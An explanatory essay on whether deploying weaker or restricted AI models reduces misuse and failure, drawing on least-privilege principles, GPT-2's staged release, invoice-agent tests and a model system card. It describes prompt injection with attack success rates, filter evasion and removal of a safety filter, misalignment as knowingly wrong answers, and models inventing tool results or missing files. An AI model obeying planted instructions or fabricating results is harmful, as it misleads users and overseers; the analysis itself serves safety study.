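# Deploying less AI capability than is available: does it reduce misuse and failure?

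## What it means to deploy less capability than is available

Graduated capability is the practice of giving each user or task only as much AI ability as it needs, even when more is available. A developer of large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, reason and operate other software) usually has several models, from small, cheap ones to the strongest it has trained. It can also run the same model with more or less computation per answer. It therefore has to decide how much ability to provide, to whom and for which work. Many of these decisions depend on price, since small models cost less to run. Some developers and safety researchers also argue that unneeded ability gives attackers more to exploit and lets the system's own errors do more damage. Critics answer that weaker models make more mistakes, that defenders need the same skills as attackers,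 and that withheld ability builds up and arrives later in one larger jump.

### Two claims that need different evidence

The safety argument makes two claims. The misuse claim is that a less capable system gives people with harmful aims less to exploit. The failure claim is that a less capable system goes wrong on its own less often, or does less damage when it does. One can consistently accept either claim and reject the other.

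*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. How much a restriction achieves against misusers depends on the model's uplift, meaning how much it improves a person's chance of success over what they could do without it. A model that explains lock-picking gives almost no uplift to someone who already owns a good book on the subject. Uplift should therefore be measured against the outside substitute, which is the best comparable model or tool that a misuser can get elsewhere and is outside the developer's control.

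The other complication is dual use, where the same knowledge or skill serves both protective and harmful ends. Anderljung and Hazell describe a case from drug discovery. MegaSyn is a program that proposes new drug molecules and normally penalises predicted toxicity. In 2021 two researchers made it favour toxicity instead by swapping a 1 and a 0. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, they had a list of over 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. The program used the same knowledge to find poisons that it normally uses to avoid them. The researchers had also built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a misuser with their skills could have built a substitute.

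The effect of deploying less capability on failure probably depends on the kind of failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, distinguishes two ways a system can cause harm that nobody asked for. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for example by giving confident answers that it knows are wrong. In a mistake, the system does not know that harm will follow, as when an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Less capability plausibly reduces harm from misalignment, because concealment and long-range planning take skill, but it plausibly increases harm from mistakes. The first of the paper's four remedies for mistakes is to improve the AI's capabilities, followed by keeping AI out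 of situations with extreme stakes, verifying its actions, and deploying it in stages.

Anyone who claims that deploying a weaker model reduces failure therefore has to say whether failures become less frequent or less harmful. A weaker model will probably make more mistakes on ordinary work, so the claim holds only if each mistake does less harm or if a drop in knowing misbehaviour outweighs the extra mistakes. Neither condition is met just because a model is weak.

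### Capability is not permission

A limit on capability changes what a system is able to work out or do, while a limit on permission changes what it is allowed to access, including which files it can read, which tools it can call, and whether it can reach the network. A system can be limited in one way and not the other. A highly capable model with no tools can still explain to its user how to make a poison, and a weak model with an administrator's password can delete a company's database.

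*The Family of "Least X" Principles*, a page of the Delegation Risk Framework (an online collection of design rules for systems that combine several AI components), treats intelligence and privilege separately and gives examples. A component that writes code needs high intelligence, but it needs only read access to the specifications and no power to deploy what it writes. A component that checks security needs only medium intelligence, but it has to read the configuration of live systems. Setting intelligence and privilege to the same level would therefore be wrong for both components.

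"Capability" can refer to what a model is able to do, but in computer security it has long meant a kind of permission. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) defined it as an unforgeable ticket which proves that its holder may access a particular object. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) applies this older sense to AI by limiting which tools an agent can see at each step of a job. For example, an agent that only has to summarise an email does not need tools for sending or deleting email while it reads a message that an attacker may have written. The method reveals a high-risk tool only when the goal requires it and a trusted source has confirmed the authorisation. On the researchers' own benchmark, this stopped attackers from triggering such tools through prompt injection, which hides instructions in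 text that an agent will read. Tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern, but the defence failed when an injection could forge the authorisation. These results are useful evidence about restricting permissions, but not about whether a weaker model would have been safer, because the underlying model was exactly as capable as before.

### Five ways to limit capability

The simplest way to deploy less capability is to use a smaller model, which has fewer parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and often narrower training. For a simple classification job, *The Family of "Least X" Principles* recommends a one-billion-parameter model trained for that job rather than a general model with 70 billion parameters. The smaller model's limits apply to every user and every request.

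A developer can also keep the large model and lower its reasoning effort, which is how much computation it may use before it answers or acts. *The Family of "Least X" Principles* proposes such budgets. For example, a forecasting component might start with one second and request up to ten if the problem warrants it. The page argues that deceiving an overseer takes computation, so a tight budget leaves little room for deceit. However, it offers no measurements, and careful honest work also takes computation.

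Fallback on certain topics is more selective. Most requests go to the strong model, and flagged requests go to a weaker one instead of being refused. The flagging is usually done by a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads the conversation and decides whether the main model may answer. Classifiers can block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. Anderljung and Hazell found that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, refused a request for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They suggest that a user could get a violent image past such a filter by asking for a horse in a puddle of red liquid. A fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, because a user with a harmless request still gets an answer from the weaker model.

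Developers can also remove the capability from the model. They can filter the training data, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for DALL-E 2, or try to train the knowledge out afterwards. Shah and colleagues call full removal ideal in principle but technically elusive so far, and warn that it may harm beneficial uses too much to be practical. Related proposals for "least-privilege language models" would build adjustable limits into the model's internals.

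Finally, the developer can set access based on who the user is rather than what they ask. Under trusted access, vetted users get capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. Anderljung and Hazell suggest borrowing banks' "know your customer" checks and comparing users against lists of known scammers or sanctioned entities.

Access by user and fallback both address misuse but do little about failure, because a trusted user with an ordinary request still gets the strongest model, including its faults. They also work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer cannot restrict use after release. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, another image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. A small model stays small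 after it is downloaded, but somebody can train a removed capability back into a model.

### From least privilege to "least intelligence"

Deploying less capability than is available extends least privilege, the computer-security rule that a program or user gets only the access its job requires. The rule is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprints the passage for a university course in computer security. The passage already claims that the rule reduces both failure and misuse. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it makes improper uses of privilege less likely by reducing the interactions among privileged programs. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when they suspect misuse. The rule concerned only access, which made sense when a program could do little beyond what its code spelled out.

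Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is relevant to choosing among the modern methods. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion. A faulty permission mechanism tends to refuse people, who complain, so the fault is found quickly, whereas a faulty exclusion mechanism tends to let people through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Trusted access follows this advice, but a fallback goes against it, because everybody gets the strong model until a classifier flags something.

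Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals, extended the idea from access to thinking. Their minimality principle, or "principle of least everything", concerns the first sufficiently advanced AI, at a stage when a slightly more powerful system is also slightly more dangerous. Under this principle, developers should have the AI carry out the least dangerous plan that will do the job. The safest plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan involves fewer physical steps that look risky. If searching for strategies across every possible domain is dangerous, then routine operations should search within a single domain, and wider searches should be rare, visible to the programmers and subject to their approval. The argument was about systems that did not yet exist, and it rests on reasoning alone.

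In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made an engineering case for task-sized systems. He described advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translation or design, rather than one agent that does everything. He argued that optimising a system for a bounded task removes its other abilities, provided that the developer penalises computation and unwanted side effects. An efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, just as a race car cannot carry a load of passengers. Developers can also control what enters and leaves each component, and a component cannot perform a task that depends on information it never receives.

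Drexler would limit a system's task but not its knowledge. A translation service might benefit from deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, and he considered such a service safe so long as it used all that knowledge for translating. The expectation that efficiency would remove surplus abilities has held up less well. General-purpose language models now translate and plan with the same parameters, so they come with surplus abilities that a developer has to work to remove.

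Under the "least intelligence" rule of the Delegation Risk Framework, each component should have the minimum cognitive capability that its task needs. The framework's *5-Minute Introduction* calls this the "dumbest implementation that works". The stated reason is that limiting a component's power to optimise limits the damage even if the component turns out to be misaligned. Under the rule, designers should try hard-coded rules first, then algorithms, then narrow trained models, and most components should need nothing more capable. To detect SQL injection, a common attack on databases, the framework prefers ordinary code that parses the query to a language model asked whether the query is secure. This is a favourable case for the claim that deploying less capability reduces failure, since a parser can be both the simpler tool and the more reliable one. It works because programmers can specify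 the job completely, which nobody has managed to do for much of the work people want from language models.

The framework sets out the rule clearly but provides no evidence for it. According to its *About This Site* page, the whole framework is exploratory writing, its numbers are illustrative, and it has not been tested at scale on AI systems.

### The misuse-use tradeoff

Nearly every restriction that stops bad uses also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios:

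- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The value ratio equals 1 when misuse does exactly as much harm as use does good. A product above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys value. (In prose the paper defines targetedness the other way up, as lost use over prevented misuse. The formula is the version that fits the argument.)

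Suppose a model's benefits are worth 100 times the harm from its misuse, so the value ratio is 0.01. A restriction then needs a targetedness ratio above 100. If it prevents half of the misuse, it must remove less than 0.5% of the legitimate value. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI classifier that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of other text, a ratio of just under 3. They doubt that this is targeted enough.

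Anderljung and Hazell expect capability restrictions to be poorly targeted in general, because developers impose them long before any harm, when they know little about the context. A question about the most effective ways to hack a certain network might come from a criminal or from a security professional hired by the network's owner. Police and courts act later and know more, which is why society mostly deals with deliberate harm after the fact. Anderljung and Hazell still defend capability restrictions where later measures would not suffice, where the potential harm is very large, or where a restriction barely affects legitimate use. Chemical weapons meet the first two conditions, since defence is difficult and punishment comes too late for the victims. In that case they would restrict access even though determined actors could train their own models, because fewer people would then be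 capable of the harm.

### Three gaps that go by the name of overhang

The two ratios describe a restriction at a single moment, but the gap between what AI systems can do and what is in use or publicly known can change over time, and it can close suddenly. People call this gap "capability overhang", though they use the term for at least three different gaps.

Some of a model's ability may go unused because its users have not yet given it the right instructions, tools or additional training. Companies, hospitals and security teams may also be slow to adopt a model that is already on sale and whose abilities are known. Finally, a laboratory may work internally with a stronger model than any it sells.

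Graduated capability affects each of these gaps differently. Holding back a model directly widens the laboratory's lead. A fallback leaves untapped ability in a product already on the market, where a jailbreak (an input or method that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block) may suddenly release it. Adoption is slow even without restrictions, but limiting access to vetted users delays it further for everyone else. People disagree about how dangerous the gaps are, most sharply over the unreleased models of 2026.

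### A worked example

A small calculation helps show what the argument depends on. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured. It uses the method in the framework's *5-Minute Introduction*, which multiplies the probability of each thing that can go wrong by the damage it would do, then adds up the results.

A developer can release a strong model or a weak one. Users bring 1,000,000 ordinary tasks. The strong model errs on 1% of them and the weak one on 2%, and each error does 1 unit of harm. Misusers make 50 attempts. They succeed 80% of the time with the strong model and 10% with the weak one, and each success does 1,000 units of harm.

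| Arrangement | Harm from ordinary errors | Harm from misuse | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model for everyone | 10,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Weak model, no outside substitute | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Weak model, outside substitute that succeeds 70% of the time | 20,000 | 35,000 | 55,000 |
| Strong model with fallback to the weak one, no outside substitute | 10,000 | 8,500 | 18,500 |

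With no substitute available, the weak model halves the total harm even though it doubles the number of mistakes. The whole reduction comes from less misuse, and the claim that graduated capability reduces failure is false here. The result depends on the number of misuse attempts. With 14 or fewer instead of 50, the strong model would do less harm.

If misusers instead have an outside substitute that succeeds 70% of the time, they abandon the weak model, and misuse causes 35,000 units of harm however weak the developer makes its own product. The strong model's uplift over their next best option is now 10 percentage points, down from 70. Withholding it prevents 5,000 units of harm from misuse but adds 10,000 units from ordinary error, so withholding becomes the worse choice. The two choices cause equal harm when the substitute succeeds 60% of the time.

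The fallback in the last row catches 90% of misuse attempts and diverts no ordinary tasks. The 45 caught attempts go to the weak model and do 4,500 units of harm, the 5 that slip through do 4,000, and ordinary users keep the lower error rate. This beats both of the blunt policies because the classifier is better than anyone should expect. Access to a substitute matters far more than false alarms, at least by this measure of harm. If the classifier also diverted a tenth of ordinary tasks to the weak model, the extra errors would add only 1,000 units. But if the blocked misusers can turn to the 70% tool, the total rises to 45,500, which removes most of the advantage over releasing the strong model to everyone.

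The example leaves out benefits. If only harm counted, a developer with no competitors should deploy nothing, since that would bring total harm to zero. But the strong model completes 990,000 ordinary tasks correctly and the weak one 980,000. If each correct completion is worth more than 2.5 units, the additional 10,000 outweigh the 25,000 units of extra harm, and the strong model is the better choice even when misusers have no other model to use.

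## GPT-2 in 2019: releasing the smaller models first

In the worked example, the argument for withholding a strong model depended on how much more it helped misusers than the tools they could get elsewhere. In 2019, OpenAI and its research partners tried to measure something close to this for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. This staged release is the first well-documented case of a developer holding back a language model for fear of misuse. GPT-2 wrote text but took no actions of its own, so the case tests the misuse claim and provides little evidence about the failure claim.

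### What OpenAI withheld and why

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Given an opening, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do poorly on technical ones. It also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

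OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore published only the smallest version and withheld the larger models' weights (learned parameters), the training code and the dataset. It did not expect the restriction to last and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit who did so first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was the right one.

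The table shows the four releases, with the credibility scores that readers later gave to text from each size.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | none reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

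In May OpenAI also began sharing the two larger models with selected partners in AI and security. It justified the public release of the 355-million-parameter version partly by saying that many actors could already train something similar. From then on, the schedule partly followed what outsiders could build, as it should if what matters is how much a model adds to what people can already do without it. OpenAI also staged the release to learn from the smaller models. In a paper quoted by VentureBeat, a technology news site, OpenAI researchers and Ariel Herbert-Voss of Harvard said they wanted to use those findings "to inform the actions taken with larger ones".

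### How much persuasive power the size limit removed

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote. In the August update, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the better samples to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work.

Readers' credibility scores rose by 0.65 points when the model grew from 355 to 774 million parameters, but by only 0.19 when its size doubled again. In its November post, OpenAI called this last gain low and said it made the company more inclined to release the full model. Judging by these figures, the size limit withheld very little persuasive power between August and November. Someone who wanted to write fake news could download a model whose text readers found 97% as credible as text from the one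 OpenAI was holding back.

A credibility score measures how convincing a finished text is, but not how many attempts it took. OpenAI said it feared abuse "at scale", and a spammer who has to read and discard most of the output cannot work at scale. The larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so the full model may have helped misusers more than the 0.19-point difference suggests. OpenAI published no comparable measurement of the labour saved.

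*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported three experiments on GPT-2's text. Readers were largely unable to tell it from human writing, but reading it did little to change their views on foreign policy. In these tests, even the full model gave little help to a propagandist trying to change people's minds. In an article for Brookings, a think tank in Washington, the Cornell researchers also worried that a flood of synthetic text could make citizens stop listening altogether. An experiment in which people read a few articles could not detect that effect. The researchers welcomed OpenAI's delay, but their work was not fully independent of the company, since Brundage worked there and OpenAI provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement.

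### Detection

OpenAI hoped the delay would give defenders time to learn to recognise machine-written text. By November it had trained a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI considered this too low for the detector to work alone. In August it had estimated that a deployed system would need between 99.9% and 99.99%.

Detection accuracy of 95% is too low. Suppose a website screens a million posts, of which 10,000 are synthetic, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 9,500 synthetic posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six accusations would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 synthetic posts and 990 human ones, so about one accusation in eleven would be false.

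Withholding the model could have made detection research harder, because OpenAI found that detectors were more accurate when trained on the output of larger models. OpenAI partly addressed this in May by publishing text from all four sizes, roughly 250,000 samples for each model and setting. Outsiders could then study the full model's writing without being able to run it, and the samples were of little use to spammers. This was probably the best-targeted measure of the release. The samples did not cover fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen material. Fine-tuning made detection less accurate, and outsiders could not fine-tune the full model without access to it.

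OpenAI said it published the full weights partly to improve detection of generated text. It also published its detector, and conceded that this would help adversaries evade it.

### Why the absence of misuse proves little

By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The models could still be misused. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, an OpenAI partner, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material and showed that they could produce propaganda for each ideology.

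The delay may not explain why little misuse was seen in the last months before the full release. The 774-million-parameter model had been public since August and was nearly as persuasive as the withheld 1.5-billion-parameter model. If many people had been waiting to flood the internet with synthetic news, some of them would probably have started with the smaller model. The delay could have prevented misuse in those months only by stopping people who needed the larger model, and nobody has identified any such people. Its effect in earlier months is harder to judge because the gap between the public and withheld models was wider then.

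The monitoring could also have missed a lot of misuse. People who download a model run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they ask for. OpenAI's detector was too inaccurate to search the internet for GPT-2's writing, and the company admitted that it could not know of every threat. The finding is therefore weak evidence that misuse was rare, and even weaker evidence that withholding the model kept it rare.

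### How long the limit held

In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a full-size version. Two master's students at Brown University published one before OpenAI's final release. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained how they had done it with no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. On most test sets their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

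Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being difficult, and that they had shown it was not. They also thought that large language models were the best available tool against machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. Putting their weights online ended, in practice, the limit on public access to a model of this size, which had lasted between six and nine months.

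Attempts to replicate GPT-2 did not always succeed, though. Connor Leahy trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model on at least as much hardware as OpenAI had used, but he reported in *Addendum* that it performed much worse. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 43.79 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity was 109.47, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest. He believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix, but he chose not to publish the model, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one.

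The two attempts suggest that the barrier was both money and know-how, and that published work by other laboratories was already lowering it. The Brown students, for example, could reuse most of Grover's settings. Training has since become much cheaper. Willison (2024), in *28th May 2024*, noted that anyone could by then train a model equivalent to the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20.

### Publicity, research and precedent

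Critics objected within a day. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching and research group fast.ai, set out the case for release and questioned how much the restriction limited the scale of misuse. It left open whether OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that suppressing access suits only certain kinds of dangerous technology, and that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and bad for research. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, at a time when people relied on social media more than ever for the truth.

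VentureBeat reported that others called the decision a publicity stunt. The evidence cannot settle whether publicity was OpenAI's motive. The announcement did bring the company a great deal of press coverage, but a restriction's effectiveness does not depend on the motive behind it.

The charge that the staged release harmed research is better supported. The harm fell mainly on people outside the partnerships who could not find $50,000 of computing. The Brown group had to guess how OpenAI had filtered its data, and several attempts to get details from the GPT-2 researchers failed. The dataset they built as a workaround proved useful to others. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month. Still, two students spent their time reconstructing something that already existed.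 The smaller models, the published samples and the short duration of the withholding reduced the harm.

OpenAI said it staged the release to allow time for study and to set a precedent for how laboratories publish risky work. It got the studies and had some success with the precedent. The makers of Grover and the software company Hugging Face adopted similar staged releases, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. But the restraint was voluntary, and not every developer adopted it. By November others had released larger language models than GPT-2, though OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case. By then the delay did little to keep the capability out of anyone's hands, and its remaining value was as practice for releasing models that might be more dangerous.

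Whether the staged release was worthwhile depends on how well a developer can foresee danger. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, later had doubts about developers' ability to do so. Willison (2024), in *3rd June 2024*, quotes his warning against using "imagined future risks" to justify present policy. Clark still supported the announcement's other recommendation, that governments should monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically.

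### What later releases kept

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report, described the GPT-2 release as an attempt to gain time. It proposed making better use of that time by having outside auditors examine a model during a staged release and a neutral board decide who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. GPT-2's partners were in that position because OpenAI chose them itself.

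Stability AI also staged the release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. It first let people use the model on hosted servers and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). This staging proved much more fragile than OpenAI's because it depended on keeping a file secret rather than on other people's inability to train a similar model.

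Releasing smaller models first was the part of OpenAI's method that mattered least afterwards. A developer that hosts its model can vary what each user can do with it without publishing a series of smaller ones. It can also reverse its decisions, which OpenAI could not do once people had downloaded GPT-2. Early access for chosen partners has proved more lasting. Anthropic returned to it in 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders.

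## Business agents: does a weaker model that fits the task fail less?

The failure claim is easier to judge on agents than on GPT-2. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file system, a browser or a company's accounts, over many steps with little supervision. Businesses use agents to check invoices, write software and handle email, so a mistake can mean a deleted database or a supplier paid twice. One can test the claim by running a stronger and a weaker model on the same work and counting what goes wrong, but few people have published such comparisons.

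### The invoice test

*Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (Teo, 2026), a World Economic Forum article, describes a comparison from a master's project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Teo and a co-author worked with a company that processes over $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. The article does not name the company, but *Rui Yang Teo*, an MIT student profile, places the project at a Fortune 100 healthcare firm. The pair built a system of agents that investigates invoice errors, resolves those it can and passes the rest to a person. They then tested four model configurations on the same 44 invoices.

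The most expensive configuration combined the strongest reasoning model available with a premium model for reading documents. It resolved 40 of the 44 invoices (91%) without human help, the worst result of the four configurations. A budget configuration resolved 42 (95%), and a mid-priced one resolved all 44.

Every failure occurred in one subtask, identifying duplicate invoices, where the model had to weigh five competing rules to decide whether two invoices matched. According to Teo, the strongest model deliberated too much and hedged on borderline matches that a more constrained model flagged. The test cannot show whether longer thinking causes failures more generally, because the models also differed.

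A gap of four invoices is weak evidence. If the premium and mid-priced configurations were equally good but differed on four invoices, all four would favour the same configuration one time in eight by chance. The four failures also had a common cause, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated failures would be. Teo acknowledges that the sample is small and does not treat the result as a final ranking.

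The score also treats requests for help and wrong decisions alike, because an invoice counts as unresolved whenever the system needs a person. The difference matters for safety, since an unnecessary request takes a clerk a few minutes, while a wrong decision may cost the full value of the invoice. If the premium model's failures were mostly hedging, they were the less serious kind. The test invoices contained clearly defined errors, so caution could only lower the score. On the ambiguous invoices that human teams find hardest, the same caution might prevent a bad payment.

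Even at face value, the results do not favour the weakest model, since the mid-priced configuration beat the budget one. The results seem to have depended on how well the models fitted the task and each other. One configuration kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper, weaker model to read the documents. It used about 68% more computation per invoice because the reasoning model had to clean up messy text first.

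The company's operations suggest that the choice of model may not be the main problem. One regional division processes 97% of its invoices without human intervention, while another processes only 67%. Teo attributes the difference to mundane obstacles, such as credit notes that existing systems cannot handle and suppliers with several bank accounts.

### The argument for small specialised models

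In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia make the broader argument that small models are powerful enough for most agent work, better suited to it, and cheaper. They call a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user's agent, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters.

Belcak and colleagues point out that an agent's designers take a general-purpose model, then write long prompts to confine it to a few skills. They argue that a small model fine-tuned for those skills would do as well and cost much less, since running a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can also fine-tune a small model in a few hours of computing time, so they can correct a faulty behaviour overnight.

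The software around an agent needs the model's output in an exact format. A general model has learned many formats and occasionally produces the wrong one, which causes the next step to fail. Training a small model on a single format makes this mistake less likely. The benefit comes from the specialised training, though, and a developer could in principle train a large model the same way at greater expense.

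Belcak and colleagues cite some strong evidence. xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, surpassed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two leading models of 2024, at calling software tools. The paper also compares new small models with older large ones, such as the SmolLM2 family with 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. The comparisons with older models show that a task no longer needs the largest model, but not that a small model fails less often than a large one of the same age.

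Belcak and colleagues report the main objection to their own argument. Among models of the same generation, larger ones understand language better, as predicted by scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how performance improves with size, data and computation. Large models may also generalise better by connecting ideas across languages and kinds of data. If so, a small model could match a large one on the cases it trained for and still do worse on an unexpected case. The disagreement is then about how much of the work a developer can foresee. Checking a total against a purchase order is predictable, but the credit notes and multiple bank accounts in the invoice study are less so.

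Supporters of small models accept part of this reply. Belcak and colleagues recommend mixed systems that use small models by default and call a large one when the task needs general reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that also favours small models, reserves large ones for the hardest cases, including "safety-critical judgment". A safety fallback does the reverse, sending risky requests to the weaker model. The two policies can coexist because the fallback is meant to stop users from exploiting a capable model, while the survey's policy is meant to keep consequential decisions away from a model too weak to make them.

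Others argue for smaller models on grounds of safety rather than cost. In Computer Weekly's *Smaller, safer AI models may be key to unlocking business value*, Joel Carusone, an executive at the software company NinjaOne, wrote that the surest way to make AI safer is to make it smaller. His reasons include that smaller models have limited access rights, expose less data and are easier to isolate. An administrator can, however, apply the same limits on permission to a large model. Carusone cites a survey in which 80% of firms had found agents taking rogue actions, but does not say whether the smaller models in those firms did so less often.

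### Errors and invented facts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 allows a comparison of different kinds of failure. Both are versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 is public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5, so the results describe the model itself. The main comparison is with Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable public model. Some tests also include Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that preceded Mythos 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model from a cheaper range. These models also differ in age and training, so no comparison completely isolates the effect of capability.

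Anthropic asked the models factual questions from four benchmarks, without web access, and scored each model by subtracting its wrong answers from its right ones. Mythos 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on all four because it answered more questions correctly. On three of them it also gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.8, which declined to answer more often.

Which model is safer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 questions a strong model gets 70 right and 20 wrong, while a weak one gets 50 right and 12 wrong, and each declines the rest. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the strong model is better, with a net score of 50 against 38. If a wrong answer does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a right one does good, the weak model is better. A search assistant is probably below that threshold, and an agent that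 authorises payments may well be above it.

Mythos 5, the stronger model, made things up more often than Opus 4.8 when something it needed was missing. Anthropic gave both models 500 prompts that called for a tool they did not have. Mythos 5 invented a result in 13% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 5%. In another 500 prompts, the user referred to something absent, such as a file they had not attached. Mythos 5 invented the missing material in 18% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 9%. In an invoice system, an agent that failed this way might report the contents of a document that nobody had sent.

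Greater capability does not consistently have this effect. Mythos Preview is also more capable than Opus 4.8, but it invented missing material in only 6% of cases. In the invoice test, the strongest model had the opposite problem and hedged too much. How readily a model answers when it is unsure probably depends more on how its developer trained it than on how capable it is.

On harder reasoning, the stronger models made fewer mistakes. When a user proposed a wrong answer to a scientific or mathematical problem, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached the right one more often than any Opus model in the test. In a data-analysis test with planted flaws, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 noticed every flaw but handled them differently. In one example, existing code counted missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 corrected the code and told the user, while Mythos 5 kept the zeros as a "convention" and warned that they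 distorted the averages.

### Obeying instructions planted in documents

Prompt injection is a more serious danger for business agents, because they have to read invoices, emails and web pages that outsiders wrote. The attacker doesn't need an account with the company. Weaker models are generally more vulnerable to these attacks.

Anthropic reports results from four sets of tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a benchmark of attacks that had already worked on several models. The benchmark's figures are the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, while the other figures are the share of individual attempts that succeeded. All the figures are for models using extended thinking, and lower is better.

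| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 100 attempts | not given | 9.6% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Coding, no added safeguards | 12.71% | 7.03% | 0.0% | 0.45% |
| Operating a computer, no added safeguards | 12.0% | 7.14% | 0.43% | 0.82% |
| Browsing, no added safeguards | 50.7% | 31.5% | 5.9% | 29.7% |
| Browsing, safeguards in use at the time | 24.7% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 6.5% |
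| Browsing, updated safeguards | 1.16% | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5's 4.8% was the best result so far on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the coding test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about 16 times as often as attacks on Mythos 5. The coding figure for Sonnet 4.6 is probably too high for a fair comparison, because the attacking program had practised on that model. The tests also generally favour the attacker, who had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario. A real attacker usually does not know the target system and risks detection with every attempt.

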